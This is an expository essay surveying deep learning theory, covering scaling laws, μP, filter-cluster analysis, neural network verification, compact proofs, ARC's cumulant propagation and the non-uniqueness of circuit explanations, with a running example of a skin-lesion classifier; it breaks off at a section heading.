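A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5.6%, and a loss of 2.46 to about 8.5%. This is a substantial prediction about a network that doesn't exist yet. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) counts scaling laws among the few deep learning results that researchers can extend far beyond the cases they have measured.

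But the forecast is for the average loss over all tokens, which can hide a serious failure on a few of them. Suppose one token in 1,000 is part of a drug dose, and the larger model's loss on those tokens is 7 when the company expected 2. The model then typically gives the correct token a probability of about 0.1% instead of the expected 14%. The overall loss rises by only 0.005, which is too little to notice against a forecast of 2.46.

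A scaling law also wouldn't show whether a network relies on the ink, since a whole family of networks could rely on it and still follow the law perfectly.

Nobody has established why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. Several proposed explanations involve structure in the data, but no theory reliably predicts the exponent for realistic networks. The form of the law is general, but its numbers have to be measured separately for each model family, so the company has to train small models from its own family to find the 0.85.

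### Carrying a learning rate from narrow networks to wide ones

Training is slow if the learning rate is too low and can fail if it is too high. Engineers can try many rates on a small network, but doing so on a very large one takes too much computation. Copying the small network's best rate to the large one is risky. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang and colleagues trained simple image networks with the usual settings and found that the best rate shifted about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192 units. The narrowest network's best rate gave very poor results on the widest one.

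The reason is that a unit adds up more inputs in a wider network. Suppose the previous layer has n units, and a training step changes each of the unit's incoming weights by η. If all these changes push the unit's total in the same direction, the total changes in proportion to η × n. With the same learning rate, the total would change 32 times as much at each step in a network 32 times as wide.

The maximal update parametrization, or μP, corrects for this by dividing the learning rate for the middle layers by the increase in width. This version of the rule is for Adam, a common training method that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate. Going from 256 units to 8,192 is a 32-fold increase, so a best rate of 0.003 on the narrow network becomes 0.003/32, or about 0.00009, on the wide one. μP also has rules for the starting weights and for the first and last layers.

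With these rules, after the built-in correction for width, the best learning rate for a narrow network stayed close to the best for wider ones. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights, transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much computation as the full training run. They warned that the settings might not carry over to different data or tasks, and that settings meant to prevent overfitting don't transfer this way.

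Engineers still use μP, and *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) extends it to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of many specialised blocks. But the theory behind it seems to be wrong about most of training. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), Kosson, Welborn and colleagues checked the assumption that the small changes to the weights push in the same direction. If μP's assumptions were right, the relative effect of a given relative change in a layer's weights on its output would grow in proportion to the square root of the network's width. In the language models they trained, this was true only briefly at the start. After that, the effect was about the same at different widths.

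Kosson and colleagues found that for the rest of training, the transfer depends on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Over time, the size of each update relative to the weights comes to depend on the learning rate multiplied by the decay setting. μP transfers well in practice when engineers divide the wide network's learning rate by 32 and multiply its decay setting by 32. This leaves the product unchanged, so relative updates end up the same size in both networks. According to μP's own theory, they should be smaller in the wide network by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. The researchers conclude that μP mainly makes the start of training gentler, and that engineers can largely replace it by raising the learning rate more gradually.

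A rule can work well for reasons that differ from the theory behind it, so it is risky to extend the rule to new cases just because the theory seems to allow it. The original theory of μP covered only changes in width. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reports that a learning rate tuned with μP on a small 12-layer network carried over to wider image networks of similar depth, but not to a substantially deeper one.

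μP solves a problem for whoever trains the network. The hospital has a different problem, because a well-chosen learning rate could have made B better at finding ink.

### The aims of learning mechanics and the case against it

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* does not promise to solve the hospital's problem. It states that learning mechanics should be explicit about its limits and should not try to describe everything, and predicts that it will break down for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special networks. Learning mechanics will also be too low-level to answer questions of meaning on its own, according to the paper, such as whether B responds to ink. The paper leaves those questions to mechanistic interpretability, the study of features and circuits in trained networks. The hope is that learning mechanics will put that field's assumptions on firmer foundations.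 In the Imbue interview, Simon says deep learning probably won't have an end-to-end theory for a while, but he hopes today's pockets of understanding will join up within about a decade.

Singular learning theory pursues a similar goal with different mathematics. It builds on a framework that Sumio Watanabe set out in 2009 and starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights can compute the same function. For n training examples, the theory scores each kind of solution by roughly n × loss + λ ln n, and a lower score is better. The number λ is lower when more settings of the weights come close to that solution. In an invented example, the ink rule has a loss of 0.30 and a λ of 10, while a rule about colour and outline has a loss of 0.20 and a λ of 100. The ink rule has the better score until there are about 8,100 photographs. If the ink rule's loss were 0.21, it would have the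 better score until there were about 104,000. The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner that considers all possible settings of the weights, which ordinary training resembles only loosely. Researchers in this tradition try to explain training as a series of abrupt shifts from one kind of solution to another.

The authors argue that a theory would help with safety, starting with making AI easier to regulate. They think some regulation will probably be necessary, and that it is hard to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly. Simon says in the interview that a theory could provide better terms for describing these systems than the number of training tokens or the amount of computation. He thinks guarantees and understanding are needed most where powerful systems make high-stakes decisions in real time. Albrecht compares the situation to judging a bridge without engineering theory,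 when the most one can say is that it hasn't fallen down yet.

The comparison overstates what the current theory can do. An engineer can calculate the load at which a particular bridge will fail, but none of the five kinds of evidence provides a similar figure for a particular network on unfamiliar inputs. The regulatory argument is more modest and more convincing, since even a coarse theory might help regulators decide which quantities to measure.

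Some critics object that decades of work have not produced a theory of deep learning. Proponents reply that successful deep networks are fairly recent and give theorists much more to measure, that many more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. These are good reasons not to give up, but they don't settle what kind of theory will emerge. Other critics say that theorists understand only toy networks. Proponents agree that a theory of large language models will take considerable time, but point out that partial theories such as scaling laws and μP are already useful.

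The most important objection for the hospital is that we need a theory of data instead of a theory of deep learning. The authors answer that we need both, and list a theory of natural data among their open problems. Surgeons mark suspicious lesions, but equations about weights don't include that fact, so a theory of training could predict B's rule only if it were given a good enough description of the photographs.

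The final objection is that AI might understand itself before people do. The paper responds that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that human oversight requires a theory people can follow. The prediction about breakthroughs could soon be out of date, but the point about oversight would hold even if AI found the theory first.

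Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical about how much existing theory helps with reliability. Most predictions in deep learning hold only in closely related settings, unlike the law of gravity, which applies both to objects on Earth and to the Moon's orbit. Researchers often cannot use theory to specify in advance when a network will remain reliable, and no general method dependably identifies inputs outside the range of the training data. Nguyen also cites adversarial examples, in which a change too small to see makes a network confidently wrong. In other technologies, engineers test whether a system behaves as theory says it should, but Nguyen argues that in AI, testing substitutes for that theoretical understanding.

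Nguyen makes an exception for scaling laws and for theories of very wide networks, including their predictions about learning rates. Both extend what we know about small networks to larger ones. They may not help the hospital, which needs to extend what it knows about B to different photographs, such as those taken with a new camera.

### Measuring one filter at a time

Kanter's group examines the inside of the network with a three-stage method. *The mechanism underlying successful deep learning* (Tzach, Meir and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels. Meir and colleagues extended it to CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels.

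1. Train the whole network in the usual way.
2. Cut it after a chosen layer, freeze the weights before the cut, and train a new output layer on the activity at that point.
3. Silence every connection into the new output layer except those from one filter, and run labelled images through the network.

For CIFAR-100, the third stage produces a 100-by-100 table for each filter. The entry in row i and column j is how strongly, on average, the filter pushes the network towards label j when the correct label is i. The researchers divide every entry by the largest one and keep only those above a threshold. They then reorder the labels so that the remaining entries form square blocks, which they call clusters, along the diagonal.

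For example, suppose a filter pushes towards both "oak" and "maple" whenever the image shows either tree. The two labels form a cluster of size 2, and the filter narrows 100 labels down to these two but doesn't distinguish between them. If the filter also pushes towards "bus" when the image shows an apple, that entry falls outside the cluster and counts as noise.

The group summarises a layer with three formulas, in which F is the number of filters, K the number of labels, c the average number of clusters per filter, s the average cluster size, and n the average number of noise entries per filter.

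signal = s × c × F / K

internal noise = signal × (s − 1) / (K − 1)

external noise = n × F / K²

The signal is the average number of times a label appears in the layer's clusters. Internal noise comes from other labels in the same clusters, and external noise comes from the entries outside them. Layer 10 of the image network VGG-16 has 512 filters. Each filter has, on average, 2.6 clusters of size 2.0 and 16.3 noise entries. The layer's signal is 2.0 × 2.6 × 512 / 100, or about 26.6. Its internal noise is about 0.27 and its external noise about 0.83.

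The following values come from applying the formulas to Meir and colleagues' measurements for five layers. The accuracy is for the cut network with its new output layer, and the ratio is the signal divided by the external noise.

| Layer | Filters | Accuracy | Signal | External noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 35.2% | 11.9 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 128 | 43.9% | 18.3 | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 256 | 57.7% | 19.4 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
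| 10 | 512 | 75.2% | 26.6 | 0.8 | 32 |
| 13 | 512 | 74.5% | 67.0 | 14.2 | 4.7 |

Meir and colleagues state that the external noise at layer 4 is about 29, but this doesn't follow from their measurements. With 552.4 noise entries per filter and 128 filters, the noise is 552.4 × 128 / 10,000, or about 7.1. A layer with 512 filters would give about 28, so they may have used the wrong number of filters. The signal at layer 4 is therefore 2.6 times the noise, whereas the published value makes it smaller than the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio still rises steeply between layers 4 and 10, but less steeply than the published value implies.

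Layer 13 is a more serious problem for the theory. Its ratio is about a seventh of layer 10's, yet accuracy is almost the same. Meir and colleagues regard layers 11 to 13 as redundant for such small images. This redundancy explains why accuracy stops rising, but not how the ratio can fall so far with hardly any loss of accuracy.

Experiments that remove weights give better evidence that the clusters matter to the network's answers. Meir and colleagues set about 95% of the weights in VGG-16's new output layer to zero, keeping only those that belonged to clusters. After a little more training, accuracy returned to about 75.2%. *Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi* (Koresh, Gross and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on a different kind of network. Removing about 94% of the final weights according to the clusters left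 accuracy at about 77% after brief retraining, while removing a similar share at random left it at about 53%.

### Why a shared pattern does not justify equal trust

The pattern also appeared, with some exceptions, in a second architecture, EfficientNet-B0. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy rose from 25.9% after the first stage to 86.7% after the last, while the noise per filter fell from about 1,208 entries to 32. On ImageNet, with 1,000 labels, accuracy rose from 2.2% to 75.0%, and noise fell from about 50,400 of the million entries in each table to about 1,060. The decline in noise on ImageNet was not perfectly steady, and the group lacked the computing power to repeat the test with VGG-16.

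Comparing the two architectures gives the theory less support. On CIFAR-100, the ratio is about 11 for EfficientNet-B0's last stage and 32 for layer 10 of VGG-16, although EfficientNet-B0 is over 11 percentage points more accurate. Meir and colleagues concede that such ratios need not match accuracy across architectures. They suggest that EfficientNet-B0 is more accurate because its signal is stronger. They put that signal at about 64, but their measurements give 46. Tzach and colleagues had earlier been more confident, and used the ratio to explain why one VGG variant was more accurate than another.

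Koresh and colleagues extended the method to a vision transformer, an image network in which each part of the image can draw on information from every other part, and measured single units instead of filters. Across its seven blocks, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 46.4% to 81.1%, and the ratio rose from 1.74 to 3.28, with one small dip at the fifth block. These ratios count both internal and external noise. Calculated the same way, the ratio for layer 10 of VGG-16 is about 24, roughly seven times the transformer's final ratio, even though VGG-16 is less accurate. The transformer results were stable for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4, but at much higher thresholds the ratio no longer generally rose from block to block.

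In *Low-latency vision transformers via large-scale multi-head attention*, a later paper from the group, Gross, Halevi and colleagues (2025) applied the measurement to whole attention heads instead of single units. They compared four versions of a network, with 4, 8, 16 or 32 heads in the last block. All four were about 81% accurate, but their ratios ranged from 277 down to 11. They say the transformer's mechanism differs quantitatively from that of convolutional networks.

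The group has therefore found a pattern that several kinds of network share, but the ratio can't serve as a common standard of trust. Judged by the ratio, VGG-16 would rank above a more accurate network, and four networks with almost the same accuracy would get very different ratings. Testing the networks on held-out data takes less work and compares their accuracy directly.

The measurement would reveal even less about the hospital's classifiers. With only two labels, each filter's table has four entries. A filter in A that detects irregular outlines and a filter in B that detects ink could both push towards "malignant" for malignant lesions and do little for benign ones, and their tables would then be the same. The hospital needs to know what in the photograph makes a filter push towards a label, but the method records only which labels it pushes towards.

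## Calculating the behaviour of one network from its weights

The hospital has the exact value of every weight in network B on file, so in principle it can calculate what B itself will do, without having to reason from what networks of B's kind usually do. Most theories of very wide networks instead average over the weights that a network might have had.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight w, and training sets w to 1 for half of all seeds and to −1 for the other half. For an input of 3, the average output over seeds is 0, but each network outputs either 3 or −3. Someone who has one of these networks can instead look up its weight and calculate its outputs for a range of inputs. If w is 1, inputs between 0 and 3 give outputs between 0 and 3. If w is −1, the same inputs give outputs between −3 and 0.

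### Proving a property for every input in a range

Formal verification means proving that a program, such as a neural network, meets a stated requirement for every input in a specified set. The hospital might take one photograph of a melanoma, let every pixel value change by up to one step of brightness, and require B to answer "malignant" for every resulting version. Testing could never cover this set, because 150,000 pixel values that can each go up, go down or stay the same give 3 to the power of 150,000 versions of the photograph.

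A verifier (the program that does the checking) instead passes bounds through the layers. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU is a common operation in network units that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The simplest bounds are intervals:

1. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1.
2. After ReLU, each unit lies between 0 and 1.
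3. The sum lies between 0 and 2.

The true range is 0 to 1, because the output is the distance between x₁ and x₂. The interval bounds are correct but too wide, since they allow both units to be 1 at once, when at least one of them is always 0. The network would meet a requirement that its output never exceed 1.5, but the interval bounds couldn't prove it.

Straight-line bounds can be tighter. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two units gives (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2, which equals 1 because the inputs cancel. Splitting the problem into cases can also tighten the bounds. If x₁ is at least x₂, the right-hand unit is 0 and the other is at most 1. In the opposite case, the units swap roles. The best current tools combine line-based bounds with splitting, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification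 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

A verifier can answer any question about a ReLU network exactly by splitting it into enough cases, but the number of cases may be enormous. Each ReLU can be on or off, so 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers skip most of these, but probably none can do so for every network, because networks can encode hard logic problems.

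The 3-SAT puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so as to satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If true is 1 and false is 0, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when the choice breaks this clause and 0 when it doesn't. Adding up one such unit per clause gives the number of broken clauses, and extra units can rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. Proving that the total never reaches 0 then proves that the puzzle has no solution. Nobody knows a method that is fast on all such puzzles, so nobody has a fast exact verifier for all networks, even those with one hidden layer. Particular cases can still be manageable. In the competition, four tools solved all 100 puzzles of this kind, which had up to 100 variables.

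### What verifiers can prove today

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems about 467 networks, which ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), proving the requirement in 1,982 cases and finding an input that violated it in the other 1,182. The runner-up, which its two developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, solved 3,108. The winner's results varied widely between tasks.

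| Task | Weights per network | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers for 100 labels | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The difficulty depends on more than size. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the transformers, but the transformers contain more kinds of operation that are hard to bound. The shares also depend on which problems people submit. For example, the designers of the transformer task had removed the problems that simple methods could solve.

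Verifiers can be wrong too. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The designers had also removed problems with known counterexamples, so false proofs would be hard to spot in this set. The organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other tasks, and α,β-CROWN once, on a task with deliberately hidden counterexamples. They eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

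The aircraft task shows how one standard can apply to many networks. Its 45 networks advise pilots which way to turn. Four requirements apply to all 45, and six more apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks. The networks passed 139 and failed 47, and the same requirement could hold for one network and fail for another.

For image classifiers, the usual requirement is that the label stays the same when pixels change slightly. A wrong label can meet this requirement, so Ladner and colleagues also give certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly under small changes. One classifier of small photographs had 83.5% ordinary accuracy and 66.0% certified accuracy, and a wider version had 85.4% and 60.3%. It is unclear which is more robust, because α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3% of the wider network's images and 6.6%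 of the other's. If all the unfinished checks had succeeded, the wider network would have had the higher certified accuracy, at 74.6% against 72.6%.

Verification can cover a distribution shift if someone can describe the shift mathematically. One task in the competition joins a classifier of handwritten digits to a network that generates slanted versions of each digit. Six tools solved all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. The proofs cover only distortions that the generator can produce. The hospital could similarly define a purple outline that fades in around a lesion and require B's label to stay the same at every strength of ink, but it would only think to do this if it already suspected that the ink affected the label.

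In *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024) judge a network's individual answers by working backwards from a condition on the output to a condition on each input, such as each of eight measurements in a diabetes test. Their tool warns against trusting an answer if a new patient's measurements break too many of these conditions. It derives the conditions from each network's weights, using the same rules for every network. In tests on 29 networks, broken conditions were strongly correlated with wrong answers. However, most layers can't be reversed exactly, so the tool approximates the reversal and can't prove that an answer is right or wrong.

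Language models are harder because a text can continue in so many ways. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) give an algorithm that tries to prove, for a trained model and a given text, that nothing added after the text, up to a set length, can change the output. They tested it on a one-layer model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bounds inside pretrained language models. Researchers often identify what an attention head does from single inputs, and this method aims to prove that the head does the same for all inputs close to the one they examined.

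### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Most verifiers prove something about the inputs close to a given input. A proof about accuracy over all inputs is much longer unless whoever writes it knows how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea on 151 small transformers that differ only in their random seed, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Each transformer receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest.

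There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough for a computer to run them all. Doing so proves the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but the number of inputs grows 64-fold with each extra number in the sequence. The researchers looked for shorter proofs by studying one of the networks closely. Its attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number's size multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so in the sequence 39, 39, 39, 40, the 40 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 39s share the rest.

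A moderately short proof uses the fact that attention averages over its inputs. For the sequence 12, 50, 31, 7, the researchers prove that the network must be right if it is right on every sequence containing only the largest number (50), the last number (7) and at most one of the other two values. They therefore need to check only sequences with up to three distinct numbers. Shorter proofs also use the explanation of how attention depends on size, and assume the worst about whatever that explanation leaves out.

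| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are about 99.9% accurate in every row, so the percentages fall because of gaps in the explanation. Among proofs of the same length, the proved accuracy tended to be higher for networks that fitted the simplified explanation more closely. A bound of this kind can therefore be used to grade the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method this way, as a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a worst-case limit on performance.

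The proof strategies transferred well between networks trained from different random seeds. For the proof that checks up to three distinct numbers, the standard deviation of the bound across the 151 networks was 0.9 percentage points. Gross and colleagues also applied the technique to 604 more networks trained on sequences of other lengths.

This transfer does not require the networks to share a mechanism. For each strategy, the researchers prove that, for any weights in this architecture, the number their program computes from the weights is never higher than the network's true accuracy. They then run the program on each network. If one seed had produced a network that found the largest number in some other way, the explanation carried over from the other networks would have been wrong for it, and the program would have returned a low number. That number would have been a weaker guarantee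 of the network's accuracy, but still a true one.

The main obstacle to doing this for larger networks is that unexplained errors compound. If each layer could at worst double the error it receives, ten layers could multiply an error about a thousandfold. In a real network the errors may mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can show why they cancel. In one attempt, the researchers approximated three of the network's matrices separately. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing.

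Another obstacle is that researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task, as *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) notes. The paper proposes starting from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in many layers of a model with one shared set of features. A single procedure could then turn any model's crosscoder into a proof. For a language model with 33 million weights, this gave a meaningful limit for individual layers but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises because several features act on the same unit at once. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30% of the total influence on a unit. A modified training method raised this share to 80%, but the crosscoder's errors in describing the model's activity also rose by about 20%.

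### Estimating an average without running the network

One way to stop errors from compounding like this is to settle for a good estimate instead of a proved limit. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies AI safety, takes this approach. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents cumulant propagation, a method for estimating a network's average output over random inputs. The usual method, sampling, runs many random inputs through the network and averages the results. Cumulant propagation calculates the estimate from the network's weights without running any inputs.

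Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are the units' averages. Second-order cumulants are the variances of single units and the covariances, which measure how pairs of units vary together. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution, or bell curve.

1. Choose the highest order to track, and write down the cumulants of the inputs. For independent inputs from a standard normal distribution, the averages are 0, the variances are 1 and all the rest are 0.
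2. Wherever the network multiplies by weights, convert the cumulants with an exact formula.
3. Wherever it applies ReLU or a similar function, convert them with a series that leaves out the smaller terms.
4. At the output, read off the averages.

For the two-unit network above, with standard normal inputs, x₁ − x₂ has an average of 0 and a variance of 2. The average of ReLU for such a variable is its standard deviation divided by √(2π), which is 0.564. The two units together give an average output of 1.128. This calculation is exact, while an estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.085.

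Covariances matter because units are often related. These two are never both positive, so their covariance is negative, at −0.318. The output's variance is 0.73. Leaving out the covariance would give 1.36 and distort the averages calculated for any later layer. In deeper networks the calculation is only approximate, because ReLU's outputs aren't normally distributed. The approximation is better in wider networks, because a sum of many weakly related numbers is close to normal.

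To reach a typical error of ε by sampling takes about 1/ε² runs. Each run takes about n² operations if every layer has n units, so the total is of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the best version of their method needs time of order n/ε², which is less by a factor of n. The theorem has several conditions:

- The number of layers stays fixed as the width grows.
- The weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, as in a network before training.
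- The inputs follow a standard normal distribution.
- The function applied in each unit is a polynomial, which ReLU is not.
- The target error is small, with ε² at most of order 1/n², but it doesn't shrink faster than every power of 1/n.

The algorithm uses the weights of one particular network to estimate an average for that network. But the theorem limits the squared error only when averaged over random choices of weights, so the estimate for an unusual network could be much worse.

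In experiments, the method also worked for ReLU. For random networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of over 100. The researchers checked the estimates against about 17 billion samples. With two hidden layers the advantage was around 1,000-fold, but with eight the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and in the current code, steps that make up a small part of that count take most of the time.

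### Rare events and trained networks

The method is especially promising for rare events. Wu and colleagues tested this by changing the last step of the network so that it outputs 1 if a unit's value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of that event. They allowed roughly the computation needed for 5,695 samples. If an event has a probability of 1 in 570,000, there is about a 99% chance that it won't occur in any of those samples, and the estimate will be zero. Cumulant propagation estimated such probabilities with a typical error of under 30%. It was more accurate than every other method they tried until the probability was nearly as low as 1 in 57 million.

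This method calculates an event's probability from the shape of the distribution, whereas sampling can only count events that have occurred. It could help estimate the probability of the severe failures that a test on 10,000 photographs would probably miss. ARC also hopes to train networks against such estimates, so that a network could learn to avoid a disaster that never came up in training.

The hospital can't use the method on B yet. It would need a formula for the distribution of skin photographs, but it has only a collection of photographs. It would also need a formula for what counts as a failure. In the experiment, failure depended only on the network's output, but whether "benign" is a dangerous answer depends on the lesion.

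Above all, B is a trained network, and training gives its weights structure that the error estimates for random weights don't account for. Perhaps for this reason, when the researchers used their method to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares the programme to a proof by induction in which random networks are part of the base case and trained networks are the much harder inductive step. The researchers suggest separating the weights into a structured part and a random part, which may require a record of the training. Even very small trained networks can be hard to analyse, and ARC's *AlgZoo* includes some with fewer than 1,500 weights that nobody has yet explained.

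The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls its wider conjecture the matching sampling principle. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* presents the conjecture that, for any architecture and any degree of precision, some method that works from the weights will estimate at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that architecture. The researchers conjecture the same for trained networks if the method also has access to the training history. Both versions are unproved.

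If the conjecture is right, it will be a universal theory that is applied to one network at a time. Verification and compact proofs already work this way on a smaller scale, with one algorithm or theorem serving many networks and a computer working out a separate result for each. A network can therefore need its own calculation without needing the separate theory that Strad worried about. The effort of studying each network depends on how much of the work a computer can do. For compact proofs, people still have to supply the hardest part, a correct explanation of how the network reaches its answers.

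## Explaining one network's mechanism, and whether the explanation is unique

Researchers mostly explain a network's mechanism by experiment. They take one trained network, pick something it does, find the parts responsible and work out what those parts compute. The argument for studying every network separately depends on this work, but two competent teams studying the same network would often reach different explanations.

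### From a behaviour to a tested explanation

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, set out the usual procedure. For the sentences about John and Mary, it would go roughly like this:

1. Choose a behaviour and some examples. Here, the network completes the sentence with "Mary" and not "John".
2. Choose the size of the parts to study, such as whole attention heads or single units.
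3. Find the circuit. Run the network on the original sentence and on a corrupted version with different names, and record all the internal activity. Then repeat one run with a single part's activity copied from the other, and see how the answer changes. This is called activation patching.
4. Interpret the circuit by proposing a job for each part, such as "this head finds the name that occurs twice".
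5. Test the interpretation with new interventions whose results it predicts.

Copying a part's corrupted activity into the original run tests whether the part is necessary. If it is, the network should stop giving the right answer. Copying the part's original activity into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient, in which case the network should give the right answer again.

Researchers can easily conclude too much from any one of these steps. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a researcher may be able to read information from a part's activity even though the network never uses it. Patching can show that a part affects the answer, but not what the part does. Neuroscientists have had the same trouble with zebra finches. When they suddenly silence a certain brain region, the bird's song breaks down at once, but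 after permanent damage to that region the song recovers. The sudden silencing had also disturbed other regions.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how a group of units can pass the usual checks and still be misinterpreted. In one experiment, a small language model had to choose between two cities as a country's capital. Setting 12 selected units to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect. But giving the selected units the values they had on other capital questions changed almost nothing, because their activity was nearly the same for every question. The answer depended on a constant signal from these units, and there was no sign that they stored facts about particular capitals, such as Paris.

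### Two explanations of one small function

The logical function "exclusive or" (XOR) gives "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose a network computes it from inputs a and b with four units:

P = ReLU(a − b)

Q = ReLU(b − a)

R = ReLU(a + b)

S = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The output is P + Q + R − 2S, and anything above 0.5 counts as "yes".

| a | b | P | Q | R | S | P + Q | R − 2S | Output |
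|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One researcher keeps only P and Q and finds that this circuit gets all four answers right. P is on for "a but not b", Q is on for "b but not a", and the answer is "yes" if either is on. Another researcher keeps only R and S and finds that this circuit also gets all four answers right. R is on when at least one input is 1, S is on when both are, and the answer is "yes" when R is on and S is off.

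The two circuits implement different algorithms in different parts of the network. Each is sufficient, and when it runs by itself, interventions on it have the effects its explanation predicts. Neither is necessary, because removing either P and Q or R and S leaves all four answers unchanged.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for alternative explanations in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. The team tried two strategies that researchers use on larger networks.

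The "where-then-what" strategy finds a circuit and then interprets it. One test of this strategy ran every possible circuit as if it were a whole network and kept those that made no mistakes. For each of these, it listed every way of reading the units as logic gates that was consistent with their activity. The test found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

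In the "what-then-where" approach, researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for parts of the network that behave like its steps. To test a match, they copy the activity of those parts from a run on one input into a run on another. The network's output should then change exactly as the algorithm's would if they made the same swap in the corresponding step. Méloux and colleagues accepted only matches that passed every such test. They tried just two algorithms, found both in the network, and counted 159 ways to map them onto it.

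The larger count exaggerates the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of a circuit in another XOR network, and the first two differ only in how the last gate would treat a combination of values that never occurs. Others really do disagree about what the units do, because they swap the roles of two units. This swap is possible because the line between "on" and "off" can go in two places.

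Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves a lot of room for alternative explanations. A network with more to do may leave less, and Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained networks on up to four logic gates at once. But they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, although each of those layers before the output had only three units.

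### Circuits in language models

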